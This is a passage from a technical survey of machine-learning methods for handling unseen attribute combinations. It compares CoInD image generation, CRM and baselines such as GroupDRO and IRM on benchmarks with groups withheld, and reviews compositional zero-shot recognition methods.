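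Their condition on the training groups is also too weak to determine every combination. It requires that each attribute value occurs and that each training group has a neighbour that differs in exactly one attribute. If the digit 0 occurs only in red and orange, and the digit 1 only in blue and green, both requirements hold, but a blue 0 lies outside the discrete affine hull.

### Images of unseen combinations

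Gaudi and colleagues tested CoInD on three datasets. Their version of Colored MNIST has ten digits and ten colours, and they trained only on combinations along the diagonal of the digit-colour grid. For Shapes3D they started from one combination and included only those that differ from it in a single attribute. For CelebA they withheld images of smiling men. The table shows the percentage of generated images in which separately trained classifiers recognised all the requested attribute values. CoInD, LACE and Composed GLIDE all combined scores for single attributes. LACE trains one model per attribute, and Composed GLIDE uses one standard diffusion model.

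| Dataset | LACE | Composed GLIDE | CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.9 | 7.4 | 52.4 |
| Shapes3D | 62.1 | 51.6 | 91.1 |
| CelebA | 24.2 | 10.6 | 8.8 |

The improvement on Colored MNIST is smaller than it looks. When the researchers gave the standard diffusion model both attributes at once, without combining separate scores, 33.1% of its images were correct. Much of its failure in the table therefore comes from how the scores are combined. Combining scores causes errors even when every digit-colour pair is present but some are rarer than others. In that setting, Composed GLIDE scored 86.1% and CoInD 99.95%.

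CoInD also varied the unspecified attribute more. When Gaudi and colleagues asked for a 4 in any colour after training on uneven data, CoInD's colours had an entropy of 2.63 bits, compared with 1.71 for Composed GLIDE and a maximum of 3.32. One would expect this if the model had partly separated digit from colour.

On faces, CoInD's images were closer to real photographs of smiling men than those from LACE or Composed GLIDE. Their Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of realism where lower is better, was 43.8, against 80.4 for LACE and 95.4 for Composed GLIDE. But the classifiers recognised a smiling man in fewer than one image in ten, possibly in part because the smiles were faint. Increasing the weight on the "smiling" score made the smiles more visible and easier to detect, with little loss of realism.

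### Classifiers trained on generated images

If a generator can produce images of the missing group, a classifier can be trained on them normally. Gaudi and colleagues tried this on CelebA with blond women withheld. They trained a standard diffusion model and CoInD on the other three groups, then generated 20,000 images with each, split evenly across all four groups. CoInD raised the percentage of images with the requested attributes from 41% to 85%. The standard model often added male features, such as beards, to images meant to show blond women.

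A small network, ResNet-18, was then trained only on the generated images to recognise blond hair. The table shows its accuracy on real test images alongside published results for methods trained on real images. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy over the four groups.

| Training images | Method | Average accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Standard training | 87.0 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
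| Real | CRM | 93.0 | 85.7 | 73.3 |
| Generated by a standard diffusion model | Standard training | 90.0 | 79.6 | 55.8 |
| Generated by CoInD | Standard training | 84.1 | 84.0 | 80.7 |

The last two rows differ only in the generator, so they give the cleanest comparison. Using CoInD's images instead of the standard generator's raised worst-group accuracy by about 25 points and lowered average accuracy by about six. Gaudi and colleagues attribute the drop to the trade-off between matching the training images and enforcing independence. Training on the standard generator's images still gave much higher worst-group accuracy than standard training on real images, so a balanced set of imperfect images may help even without CoInD.

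The comparison with CRM is less clear. CRM's results come from its original paper, which used a larger pretrained network, ResNet-50, while the new classifiers used images of only 64 by 64 pixels. CRM also had higher average and balanced accuracy, so CoInD's advantage is its more even performance across the groups.

This result covers one withheld group in one dataset. Gaudi and colleagues say that their classifier needed no external information, but their diffusion models worked on codes from the pretrained image encoder of Stable Diffusion 3, a large image generator. That encoder had probably processed many pictures of blond women. It could not specify which faces to generate, but it may have made the missing faces easier to represent.

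## What happens when one group is removed from training

The proof behind CRM assumes additive energies and a perfectly fitted classifier, but neither assumption is guaranteed to hold on real data. Mahajan and colleagues therefore compared CRM with seven other training methods on six datasets, removing one group at a time from the training data.

### The datasets and the removals

Each dataset has a class to predict and a second attribute that is correlated with it.

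| Dataset | Class to predict | Correlated attribute | Groups | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4 | 4,795 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 4 | 162,770 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 4 | 2,276 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or neither | Negation words | 6 | 206,175 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Demographic identity, such as Muslim or female | 16 | 148,304 |
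| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | Six contexts | 360 | 62,657 |

On the first five datasets, Mahajan and colleagues removed each group in turn from the training and validation data but kept it in the test data, which gave 34 tests. In all of them, the missing group lies in the discrete affine hull of the others, so CRM's theory applies if its assumptions hold. In NICO++, 23 groups already have no training images, so the researchers only had to remove those groups from the validation data.

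Every method fine-tuned the same pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and the language model BERT for text. Each method was tried with five random settings of learning rate, weight decay and batch size. The setting with the best balanced accuracy on the validation data was kept, so the missing group did not influence the choice. Results were averaged over three random seeds. The missing group may still have influenced the networks' pretraining, since such images and sentences were not removed from the pretraining data.

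### The methods compared

Standard training and Mixup do not use the second attribute. Mixup trains on blends of two examples, for instance 70% of one image and 30% of another, with the labels blended in the same proportions.

GroupDRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss on the worst group. It gives each group $g$ a weight $w_g$ and, after each training step, increases the weights of groups with a high loss $L_g$:

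$$w_g\leftarrow\frac{w_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'}w_{g'}\,e^{\eta L_{g'}}}.$$

The number $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. A missing group has no measurable loss, so the method cannot respond to it. A related limit applies when a group is present but unlabelled. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that minimising the worst loss over the known groups can then do no better on that group than standard training, or do worse.

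Logit correction (LC) and supervised logit adjustment (sLA) change the classifier's scores, or logits, according to how often each class occurs with each attribute value. If $f_y(x)$ is the score for class $y$ and $a$ is the attribute value, sLA trains the probabilities

$$\hat p(y\mid x,a)=\frac{p(y\mid a)\,e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid a)\,e^{f_{y'}(x)}}$$

and uses only the scores $f_y(x)$ at test time. In Waterbirds, the factor $p(y\mid a)$ already accounts for the fact that most birds on water are waterbirds, so the network has less reason to learn this from the background. LC uses the joint frequency $p(y,a)$ instead. This equals $p(a)\,p(y\mid a)$, and $p(a)$ cancels from the fraction, so the two adjustments are equivalent when the attribute is known. Their scores are indeed similar on most of the datasets.

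The remaining baselines are IRM and V-REx, which penalise predictors that behave differently across environments. Mahajan and colleagues do not state how they defined the environments, which could be the values of the second attribute or the groups. Their published search ranges also omit the penalty strength for both methods, which can strongly affect the results. The scores for IRM and V-REx are therefore harder to interpret than the others.

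### Scores with and without the missing group

The first number in each cell is the worst-group accuracy with one group removed from training, averaged over the removals. The number in brackets is the worst-group accuracy on the original dataset.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MultiNLI | CivilComments | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.0 (62.3) | 39.0 (52.0) | 60.5 (63.0) | 7.5 (68.0) | 55.9 (61.0) | 35.3 (35.3) |
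| IRM | 28.7 (72.3) | 40.1 (67.7) | 55.8 (69.3) | 8.1 (54.3) | 53.5 (60.3) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| V-REx | 45.6 (84.3) | 49.2 (89.0) | 59.9 (75.3) | 4.1 (69.7) | 57.5 (63.3) | 37.3 (38.0) |
| Mixup | 52.2 (69.7) | 42.8 (62.0) | 62.8 (68.3) | 14.6 (63.7) | 55.4 (61.3) | 33.0 (33.0) |
| GroupDRO | 42.3 (87.3) | 67.8 (91.0) | 63.8 (80.7) | 34.3 (57.0) | 61.6 (64.7) | 36.7 (33.7) |
| LC | 75.5 (88.7) | 57.4 (90.0) | 68.2 (80.0) | 54.3 (74.3) | 65.7 (67.3) | 35.3 (35.3) |
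| sLA | 77.3 (89.7) | 57.4 (86.7) | 63.0 (80.0) | 55.0 (71.7) | 65.6 (66.3) | 33.0 (35.3) |
| CRM | 78.7 (86.0) | 81.8 (89.0) | 73.4 (74.7) | 58.7 (74.7) | 67.9 (70.0) | 40.3 (39.0) |

CRM had the highest average on every dataset when groups were missing. Its lead over the next method was 14.0 points on CelebA but only 1.4 on Waterbirds, where the standard errors were 1.0 for CRM and 1.4 for sLA. The NICO++ result is also weak evidence, because CRM's standard error was 4.3 points and the score depends on the worst of 360 groups, which average about 49 test images each. Both NICO++ scores also come from models trained on the same images, since only the validation data changed.

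GroupDRO, LC and sLA all beat CRM on the original Waterbirds and MetaShift datasets, and GroupDRO and LC also beat it on the original CelebA. The small fall in CRM's MetaShift score, from 74.7% to 73.4%, is partly due to this low starting point.

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) leaves Waterbirds out of its tests partly because scores on it have saturated. Removing a group from training makes the dataset difficult again. GroupDRO's score fell from 87.3% to 42.3%, slightly below that of standard training.

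Most of the benefit of the invariance penalties also disappeared. With all groups present, V-REx was better than standard training by 22 points on Waterbirds, 37 on CelebA and 12 on MetaShift. With a group missing, its advantage shrank to 3 points on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA, and it was slightly worse than standard training on MetaShift. IRM went from 10 points better than standard training to 14 points worse on Waterbirds, and its advantage on CelebA fell from 16 points to one.

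These results fit the earlier argument that an environment with only one class can make the wrong predictor optimal, but they have other possible explanations, including the unreported penalty strengths and the lack of varied environments. According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), a lack of varied environments is a bigger problem for IRM in large networks.

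### How much depends on which group is missing

The averages combine tests of very different difficulty, so here are the worst-group accuracies for each removal on two of the datasets. The worst group in a test is often the one removed from training, but it need not be.

| Missing group | Standard training | IRM | V-REx | GroupDRO | sLA | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 67.0 | 58.7 | 69.3 | 59.7 | 82.3 | 83.0 |
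| Landbirds on water | 28.0 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 11.7 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 38.3 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 67.0 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 38.7 | 0.3 | 40.0 | 31.0 | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| Non-blond women | 37.7 | 31.3 | 70.7 | 75.0 | 82.3 | 81.0 |
| Non-blond men | 86.7 | 53.0 | 55.7 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| Blond women | 4.0 | 47.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 | 21.3 | 73.3 |
| Blond men | 27.7 | 28.7 | 30.3 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 88.0 |

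Removing a group can even improve standard training. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy rose from 52.0% on the full training set to 86.7% without non-blond men. Almost all men in the full set are not blond, so a network can learn to associate men with other hair colours, and removing the non-blond men removes this association. On MetaShift, standard training similarly rose from 63.0% to 80.3% without indoor cats, beating CRM by seven points.

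Removing blond women has the opposite effect. Over 94% of the blond people in the training images are women (*Project-Probe-Aggregate*, 2025), and only 1,387 images show blond men. Without the blond women, about 1% of the images show blond hair. Standard training then had a worst-group accuracy of only 4.0%.

The most extreme failures were on MultiNLI. If every contradiction in training contains a negation word, a classifier can learn that sentences without negation never contradict each other. Standard training and GroupDRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% in this test, while sLA scored 58.3% and CRM 63.5%.

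IRM sometimes outperformed standard training. With waterbirds on land removed from training, it scored 48.0%, ten points higher. If the environments were the two backgrounds, a predictor that satisfied IRM's constraint exactly would have misclassified the whole missing group, so the trained networks evidently did not satisfy it exactly. On CelebA without blond women, IRM scored 47.3% against 4.0% for standard training, though its score had a standard error of ten points. IRM's near-total failure without waterbirds on water is less surprising, because only 56 waterbirds then remain in the training data.

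It is not obvious why logit adjustment works so well. If a class never occurs with some attribute value, $p(y\mid a)$ is zero, and an implementation that uses logarithms has to replace it with a small number. If this number is tiny and the missing group is waterbirds on land, the adjusted probability of "landbird" is close to one for every training image with a land background, whatever the network's scores. These images produce almost no loss, so the network learns to distinguish the two classes using the images with water backgrounds, where both occur. This would explain the good results on Waterbirds.

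The same reasoning fails on CelebA, where sLA scored 21.3% without blond women in training and 82.3% without non-blond women. By that reasoning, a network trained with either group removed would learn only from images of men, so the two classifiers should have been similar. The networks must have learned from the women's images as well.

Mahajan and colleagues also claim that CRM beats all the baselines in the worst case. This is correct if "worst case" means each method's lowest score over the removals. On Waterbirds, the lowest score was 73.0% for CRM and 69.0% for both LC and sLA. But CRM's lowest score came when landbirds on water were removed from training, and sLA scored higher in that test (78.7%). The paper's main text also gives LC's score in that test as 69.0%, whereas the detailed results show 72.0% there and 69.0% when waterbirds on water were removed. Over the 34 tests on the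 first five datasets, CRM had the highest worst-group accuracy in 20. Its main advantage is that it avoided the very low scores that every other method had in at least one test, although even CRM fell to 31.0% in one MultiNLI test.

### Two choices behind CRM's scores

Mahajan and colleagues also tested CRM without its extrapolated bias and without its assumption that all groups are equally common at test time. The table shows worst-group accuracy with a group missing:

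| Bias | Assumed test frequencies | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MultiNLI | CivilComments | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated | Equal (normal CRM) | 78.7 | 81.8 | 73.4 | 58.7 | 67.9 | 40.3 |
| Learned | Equal | 55.7 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 30.4 | 52.4 | 31.0 |
| Extrapolated | Actual | 75.2 | 34.1 | 65.1 | 41.4 | 48.1 | 41.0 |
| Learned | Actual | 51.3 | 35.4 | 56.1 | 22.2 | 62.3 | 27.7 |

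With equal frequencies, the extrapolated bias added between 9 and 28 points. Without it, CRM would have done worse than LC on every dataset except CelebA. This supports the theory, which requires calculating the bias separately for unseen groups.

On CelebA, the assumed frequencies mattered even more. Using the actual test frequencies instead of equal ones lowered worst-group accuracy from 81.8% to 34.1% and raised average accuracy from 91.1% to 94.3%. Only 180 of the 19,962 test images show blond men, so a classifier that uses the actual frequencies seldom predicts that group. This is consistent with CRM's guarantee, because correct probabilities maximise average accuracy, which can mean lower accuracy on a rare group. But part of CRM's advantage over standard training therefore comes from assuming that all groups are equally common, which favours worst-group accuracy.

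CivilComments is an exception, because the extrapolated bias did worse there than the learned one. With the actual frequencies, worst-group accuracy was 48.1% with the extrapolated bias and 62.3% with the learned bias. The extrapolated bias would be correct under any test frequencies if the classifier fitted the data perfectly and energies were additive, but correct probabilities need not give the best worst-group accuracy.

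### More attributes and fewer groups

Mahajan and colleagues also ran the CelebA test with glasses, hats and earrings as additional attributes. Together with hair colour and gender, these form 32 groups, and the researchers again removed one group at a time. CRM learned a separate energy for each attribute. The other group-based methods treated gender, glasses, hats and earrings as a single attribute with 16 values.

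| Method | Worst-group accuracy, one group missing | Worst-group accuracy, all groups | Balanced accuracy, one group missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.9 | 0.0 | 83.5 |
| V-REx | 10.6 | 25.0 | 89.1 |
| GroupDRO | 11.2 | 0.0 | 89.1 |
| IRM | 26.6 | 40.0 | 85.6 |
| sLA | 33.0 | 26.3 | 91.7 |
| LC | 34.3 | 52.0 | 91.7 |
| CRM | 63.2 | 73.7 | 90.1 |

CRM's lead over the next method grew from 14.0 points with two attributes to 28.9 with five. One would expect this if CRM shares information between groups, for example by learning about hats from everyone who wears one. However, the comparison favours CRM because the baselines did not receive the attributes separately.

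The worst-group scores also depend on very few images. The 180 blond men in the test set are spread over eight combinations of glasses, hats and earrings, some of them rare. With all groups present, sLA averaged 26.3% over three seeds with a standard error of 26.3 points, which means that two runs scored zero and one scored 79%. LC and sLA had slightly higher balanced accuracy than CRM, although the paper's text reports CRM as the best on this measure too.

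Another experiment tested how many groups CRM needs, using artificial data. Each group followed a 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution, with additive energies by construction. With two attributes of 10 to 50 values each, CRM predicted the first attribute with about 90% accuracy when trained on 20% of the groups. With seven to nine attributes of two values each, training on 10% of the groups kept accuracy within ten percentage points of that achieved with all groups.

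For two attributes with ten values each, 20% is 20 groups, one more than the minimum that can determine all 100. If the researchers chose them at random, those 20 would rarely determine every combination, so average accuracy can be high even when the hull is incomplete. The experiment shows that CRM can work with few groups when its main assumption is true, but it doesn't test whether photographs or comments satisfy that assumption.

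### Generating images of the missing group

When blond women were removed from the CelebA training data, a classifier trained on images from CoInD, the generator of Gaudi and colleagues, had a higher worst-group accuracy than CRM. This was CRM's lowest score on the four CelebA tests. It scored between 81% and 88% on the other three, so CoInD's advantage may not extend to them.

Other recent generators address rare groups rather than missing ones. Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *DDB*, fit part of their image generator to 20–40 examples from the minority group of each class. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, need no group labels. Their method works in four steps:

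1. Sort the images of each class into clusters that look alike.
2. Teach an image generator a new "word" for each cluster.
3. Generate extra images, mostly from the rare clusters.
4. Train a classifier on the real and generated images, then retrain its last layer on a balanced generated set.

On the original datasets, this gave worst-group accuracies of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. But the method never shares clusters between classes. If the training data contains no waterbirds on land, the method has no cluster or word for them, and it cannot apply the word for landbirds on land to waterbirds.

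Methods that adjust a classifier on held-out data can have the same limitation. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last layer with a varied set of small classifiers and trains them on part of the validation data. In the original benchmarks those data contain the rare groups, but Mahajan and colleagues remove from them the group that is missing from training.

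Repainting the background could avoid this problem. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) cut out the object in each training image and use a generator to paint four new backgrounds for it from descriptions such as "lake" or "forest". They first train a network to represent the same object similarly on different backgrounds, then train the classifier with GroupDRO. The method scored 92.5% on Waterbirds, or 89.6% without the first training step.

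The method generates new backgrounds from text, so it could in principle put a waterbird on land without having seen one there in training. GroupDRO would then have examples of the missing group. Yadav and colleagues report results only on the usual benchmarks, so this remains untested. The approach also works only if someone knows that the background is the problem and the object can be separated from it. A person's gender, for example, cannot be changed this way without changing other features of the face.

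The scores of these generators are hard to compare with CRM's, even on datasets with the same name. GroupDRO scored 76.1% on NICO++ and 67.1% on MetaShift in Yadav and colleagues' experiments, but 33.7% and 80.7% in Mahajan and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the datasets come in different versions. *HSFM* (2026), for example, uses a version of MetaShift with training images of cats on sofas and beds and dogs on benches and bikes, and test images of both animals with shelves in the background. Because no training image has a shelf background, this version tests an unseen attribute value rather than a new combination of seen values.

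## Causal graphs for unseen pairs and reused mechanisms

Computer-vision researchers also study missing combinations, under the name compositional zero-shot recognition. A model must name both the object in an image and its state, as in "purple cauliflower", even though that pair never occurred in training. Papers in this field usually call the state the "attribute", but in the broader sense the state and the object are both attributes, and each pair is a group. Unlike in Waterbirds, the model must get both attributes right and may have to choose among thousands of pairs.

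### Protocols, datasets and scores

Test images show both seen and unseen pairs, and the difficulty depends heavily on which answers the model may give. *FlowComposer* (He, Li and Chen, 2026) describes the two standard protocols. In the closed-world protocol, the candidates are the seen pairs and those unseen pairs that occur in the test data. This list reveals which new pairs to expect, information that a system in ordinary use would not have. In the open-world protocol, the candidates are all combinations of known states and objects.

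| Dataset | Content | States | Objects | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Everyday objects, such as "broken computer" | 115 | 245 | 28,175 |
| UT-Zappos | Shoes, by material and type | 16 | 12 | 192 |
| C-GQA | Everyday scenes | 453 | 870 | 394,110 |
| AO-CLEVr | Rendered solids, by colour and shape | 8 | 3 | 24 |

On C-GQA, He and colleagues' method correctly labels up to 40.7% of images of unseen pairs under the closed-world protocol and up to 10.2% under the open-world protocol.

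Models usually favour the pairs they trained on. To measure this, researchers add a constant to the scores of all unseen pairs and vary it from minus infinity, where the model answers only with seen pairs, to plus infinity, where it answers only with unseen pairs. Plotting accuracy on unseen pairs against accuracy on seen pairs gives a curve, usually summarised by the area under it (AUC), which is 100 for a perfect model. Papers also report the highest harmonic mean of the two accuracies along the curve. For accuracies of 80% and 20%, the harmonic mean is 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. Picking the best point on the curve requires the test answers, so this figure is somewhat optimistic. The "seen" and "unseen" accuracies in recent papers are each the best value on the curve, and a model generally cannot reach both at once.

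Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues found in *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition* (2020) that MIT-States is poorly labelled. They asked people to choose the best word for each object's state from a list. Only 32% chose the dataset's label first, and 47% had it among their first two choices. The dataset's creators had labelled the images automatically from the text around them on the web. Atzmon and colleagues therefore dropped MIT-States and generated AO-CLEVr as a clean alternative, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still report results on MIT-States.

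### Recognition as a question about interventions

Atzmon and colleagues start from how an image comes about. European swans are white and Australian ones are black, so in a collection of photographs from Europe, "swan" and "white" go together because of a confounder, the place. In their causal graph, the state $s$ and the object $o$ are correlated in this way. Each produces its own hidden core features, $\varphi_s$ and $\varphi_o$, which together produce the image features $x$. An image of an unseen pair is then the result of an intervention that sets both labels and so breaks the correlation between them. To recognise the pair, the model asks which intervention best explains the image:

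$$(\hat s,\hat o)=\arg\max_{s,o}\;p\big(x\mid do(s,o)\big)=\arg\max_{s,o}\;p(x\mid s,o).$$

The two expressions are equal if the confounder affects the image only through the labels. In real photographs, the confounder may also affect the image directly, since the place changes the background as well as the swan. The rule ignores how common each pair was in training, so an unseen pair no longer gets probability zero. CRM does the same by assuming that all groups are equally common.

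An exact calculation would have to average over all possible core features. Atzmon and colleagues instead estimate the features from the image with two small networks and choose the pair with the lowest value of

$$\frac{\|\hat\varphi_s-h_s\|^2}{\sigma_s^2}+\frac{\|\hat\varphi_o-h_o\|^2}{\sigma_o^2}+\frac{\|x-g(h_s,h_o)\|^2}{\sigma_x^2}.$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_o$ are the typical features of a state and an object, $g$ is a network that predicts the image features of a pair, and the $\sigma$ values set the weight of each term. The first two terms involve one attribute each, but the third can combine the attributes in any way, and the training data do not determine the output of $g$ for a new pair. If $g$ were a sum of one term per attribute, the model would have additive energies, and CRM's guarantee could apply.

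The training loss has three parts. One fits the training images, and another keeps the typical features of different labels apart, because otherwise they could all collapse to the same point. The third penalises departures from four independences that the graph implies:

- The state's features are independent of the object's label, given the state.
- The object's features are independent of the state's label, given the object.
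- The two sets of features are independent of each other, given the state.
- They are also independent of each other, given the object.

For example, the features that identify a cauliflower should have the same distribution whether it is white or purple. Atzmon and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. With unlimited data, this criterion is zero only if the two variables are independent. The graph implies these independences for the true core features, but features estimated from the image may not satisfy them exactly.

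Kaur and colleagues found that a hidden common cause generally rules out such comparisons within a class. Their result differs because the features cause the label in their graph, whereas here the label causes the features.

On AO-CLEVr, with half of the 24 pairs withheld, the causal model labelled 47% of images of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 26% for label embedding, a similar model without core features. Accuracy on seen pairs fell only from 86% to 84%. Adding the independence terms to separate colour and shape classifiers doubled accuracy on unseen pairs, from 19% to 38%. In these experiments, the validation set used to decide when to stop training contained the same unseen pairs as the test set. Atzmon and colleagues report a similar trend when the two sets contained different unseen pairs.

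All the models did worse as more pairs were withheld. At the extreme, only about seven of the 24 colour-shape pairs remained in training. Linking all eight colours and three shapes in a single connected graph takes at least ten pairs, so even an additive rule could not have determined every missing pair.

The results on UT-Zappos, a dataset of shoes, are more mixed. The table gives percentages for runs in which no method used pretrained word vectors. The accuracies and harmonic means were computed without any added constant.

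| Method | Unseen pairs | Seen pairs | Harmonic mean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label embedding | 15.6 | 52.0 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| Task-driven modular networks | 6.3 | 55.3 | 11.1 | 24.5 |
| Causal model without independence terms | 22.5 | 45.5 | 29.4 | 22.2 |
| Causal model | 26.6 | 39.7 | 31.8 | 23.3 |

The modular networks, which a gating network combines differently for each pair, had the lowest accuracy on unseen pairs but the highest AUC. The causal model is no longer ahead once an added constant corrects for the preference for seen pairs. Much of its advantage on shoes therefore came from a weaker preference for seen pairs, which the constant can also produce.

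The method requires labels for both attributes and assumes that the causal graph is correct, including that states and objects have separate, stable effects. Atzmon and colleagues doubt that this last assumption holds for words such as "cute" or "comfortable", which have no obvious physical meaning.

### Objects and states as environments

In *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2022) use ideas from domain generalisation to reach a similar constraint. They treat each object as a domain when recognising states, and each state as a domain when recognising objects, and look for features that work in every domain. A model that learned "peeled" from bananas should then recognise a peeled potato.

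For recognising states, the method compares two images with the same state and different objects:

1. For each feature, calculate how strongly it affects the score of the correct state in each image.
2. Discard the features whose effects differ most between the two images, for example the top sixth.
3. Train the state classifier on the remaining features.
4. Penalise differences between the changes that the two images would make to the classifier's parameters.

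The method trains the object classifier in the same way, with the roles reversed. At test time, it adds the two classifiers' scores to the score of a model that treats the pair as a whole.

Each comparison holds the label fixed, so the method is closer to a constraint within each class than to IRM. Such a constraint was also the one that worked for the missing group in the noisy bird example. But the comparison needs at least two objects with the same state, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when a state or object occurs in only one training pair.

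The method's AUC was 30.6 on UT-Zappos, 87.0 on a set of clothing photographs and 95.6 on AO-CLEVr, between 1.3 and 2.3 points above the best earlier method on each. The separate classifiers and the whole-pair model reached 28.8 on UT-Zappos without the invariance steps, so those steps added about two points. Like the causal model, the method was less accurate than some competitors on the seen state-object pairs in UT-Zappos. It discards some of the features that exploit correlations between state and object, and such features help on seen pairs.

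### States that look different on different objects

These methods assume that a state contributes the same features to every object, but often it does not. Atzmon and colleagues point out that white wine is yellow and that a small bear is larger than a large bird. In *A Conditional Probability Framework for Compositional Zero-shot Learning*, Wu, Lai and colleagues (2025) make this their main objection to separating state from object. "Young" looks different on a tree than on a dog. Some states also fit only some objects, so a zebra can be striped but the sky usually cannot. If an image contains something blue and something striped, a state classifier that ignores the object cannot tell which of the two states describes it.

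Wu and colleagues therefore write the probability of a pair as

$$p(s,o\mid x)=p(o\mid x)\,p(s\mid o,x).$$

This equation is always true. The separate classifiers in earlier work rely on the stronger assumption that $p(s\mid o,x)=p(s\mid x)$. Learning $p(s\mid o,x)$ from the training pairs without any restriction would bring back the original problem, because a state that never occurred with an object would get probability zero. Wu and colleagues avoid this by using one state classifier for all objects and letting the object affect only which parts of the image the classifier uses.

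Wu and colleagues' network first compares the image with the names of all the objects and uses the best matches to find the relevant regions. It then uses the object features to select image patches for the state classifier, taking them from earlier layers of the network, which keep more visual detail. The final score adds the probabilities for the state, the object and the whole pair, so the method does not follow its own equation at test time. They chose a sum because multiplying small probabilities gives vanishingly small numbers.

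With a standard vision transformer, the closed-world AUC was 11.2 on MIT-States, 41.4 on UT-Zappos and 8.2 on C-GQA, compared with previous bests of 10.5, 35.1 and 7.4. Removing the object names on C-GQA lowered the AUC from 8.2 to 7.6, and also removing the object's guidance of the state classifier lowered it to 6.9. Using only the last layer's patches lowered it to 6.7, so the choice of layer mattered about as much as the two parts together. The largest reported gain, on open-world MIT-States, is measured only against methods that used the smaller ResNet-18.

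A comparison with He and colleagues' method suggests that the state need not depend on the object in this way. Their method builds on CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. It learns one movement from an image's features towards the text features of its state and another towards those of its object. A small network then predicts a weight for each movement, and the weighted sum is the movement for the pair. They added this to Troika, an existing method with separate branches for state, object and pair. The table shows closed-world AUC, with open-world AUC in brackets.

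| Method | Pretrained network | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Vision transformer | 11.2 (4.4) | 41.4 (31.2) | 8.2 (2.1) |
| Wu and colleagues | CLIP | – | – | 15.4 (3.6) |
| Troika | CLIP | 22.1 (6.8) | 41.8 (32.7) | 12.5 (2.9) |
| He and colleagues, with Troika | CLIP | 23.5 (7.5) | 46.8 (35.5) | 15.9 (3.5) |

With CLIP, the two approaches are nearly equal on C-GQA. Switching from the vision transformer to CLIP raised Wu and colleagues' closed-world score by 7.2 points, far more than any of their design choices did. When He and colleagues learned a single movement for the whole pair, accuracy on unseen pairs of shoes fell from 74.9% to 60.1%, while accuracy on seen pairs hardly changed. Learning the two attributes separately therefore helped even with a strong pretrained network.

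### Smaller concepts and analogies

Another response to context dependence is to look for smaller parts that stay the same. *Learning by Analogy* describes an image as the result of several levels of hidden concepts. A text description specifies high-level concepts such as "peacock" and "rice". These produce lower-level ones, such as a beak, wings or a colourful tail, and the lowest level produces the image. The interaction between beak and rice is one mechanism, and it works the same way for a chicken and a peacock.

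The theory combines the principle of independent mechanisms, here called causal modularity, with a principle of minimal change, under which similar high-level concepts differ in only a few lower-level ones. For example, a peacock shares most of its mechanisms with a chicken. A mechanism can combine its inputs in any way, provided that training covered those inputs, whereas additive decoders and the work of Brady and colleagues restrict how components interact.

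This helps only if a model can find the hidden concepts. A second theorem states that pairs of images and descriptions determine each hidden concept, up to its order within a level and an invertible change of scale. They also determine the links between levels. The result has four conditions:

- **No lost information:** one can recover the concepts at every level from the image.
- **Smoothness:** the probability densities of the concepts have no jumps.
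- **No links within a level:** concepts at one level are independent, given the level above.
- **Enough variation:** different concepts respond differently when the level above changes. For $n$ concepts, this takes at least $2n+1$ suitably different settings of the level above.

The proof works downwards from the descriptions, whose variation identifies the first level of hidden concepts. Variation in that level identifies the second, and so on. The user does not have to supply a graph, but the theorem assumes that the hidden concepts form such levels, and this assumption is hard to check for photographs.

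*Learning by Analogy* also introduces HierDiff, an image generator based on the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Early generation steps use the whole prompt, and later steps rely increasingly on descriptions of individual parts, which a language model writes. A penalty discourages different parts from using the same region of the image, as a rough substitute for a graph with few links. HierDiff scored 79.3 on DPG-Bench, a set of 1,065 detailed prompts, compared with 74.9 for ELLA, an earlier method also built on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

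How much of this gain comes from the theory is unclear. On prompts about relations between objects, ELLA scored 84.0 and HierDiff 86.8. A version of HierDiff that used only the whole prompt at every step scored 86.3, and one without the overlap penalty scored 87.1. These differences among HierDiff versions are no larger than the variation between training runs. The benchmark also does not withhold any pairs from training, so a high score may reflect better handling of long prompts rather than of new combinations.

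### Mechanisms carried to a new domain

Modularity also suggests that a mechanism learned in one domain could be reused in another. The theory of transportability covers when this works, that is, when data from source domains and assumptions about what differs between domains are enough to determine a quantity in a target domain. Researchers express these assumptions in a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes that point to every mechanism that may differ.

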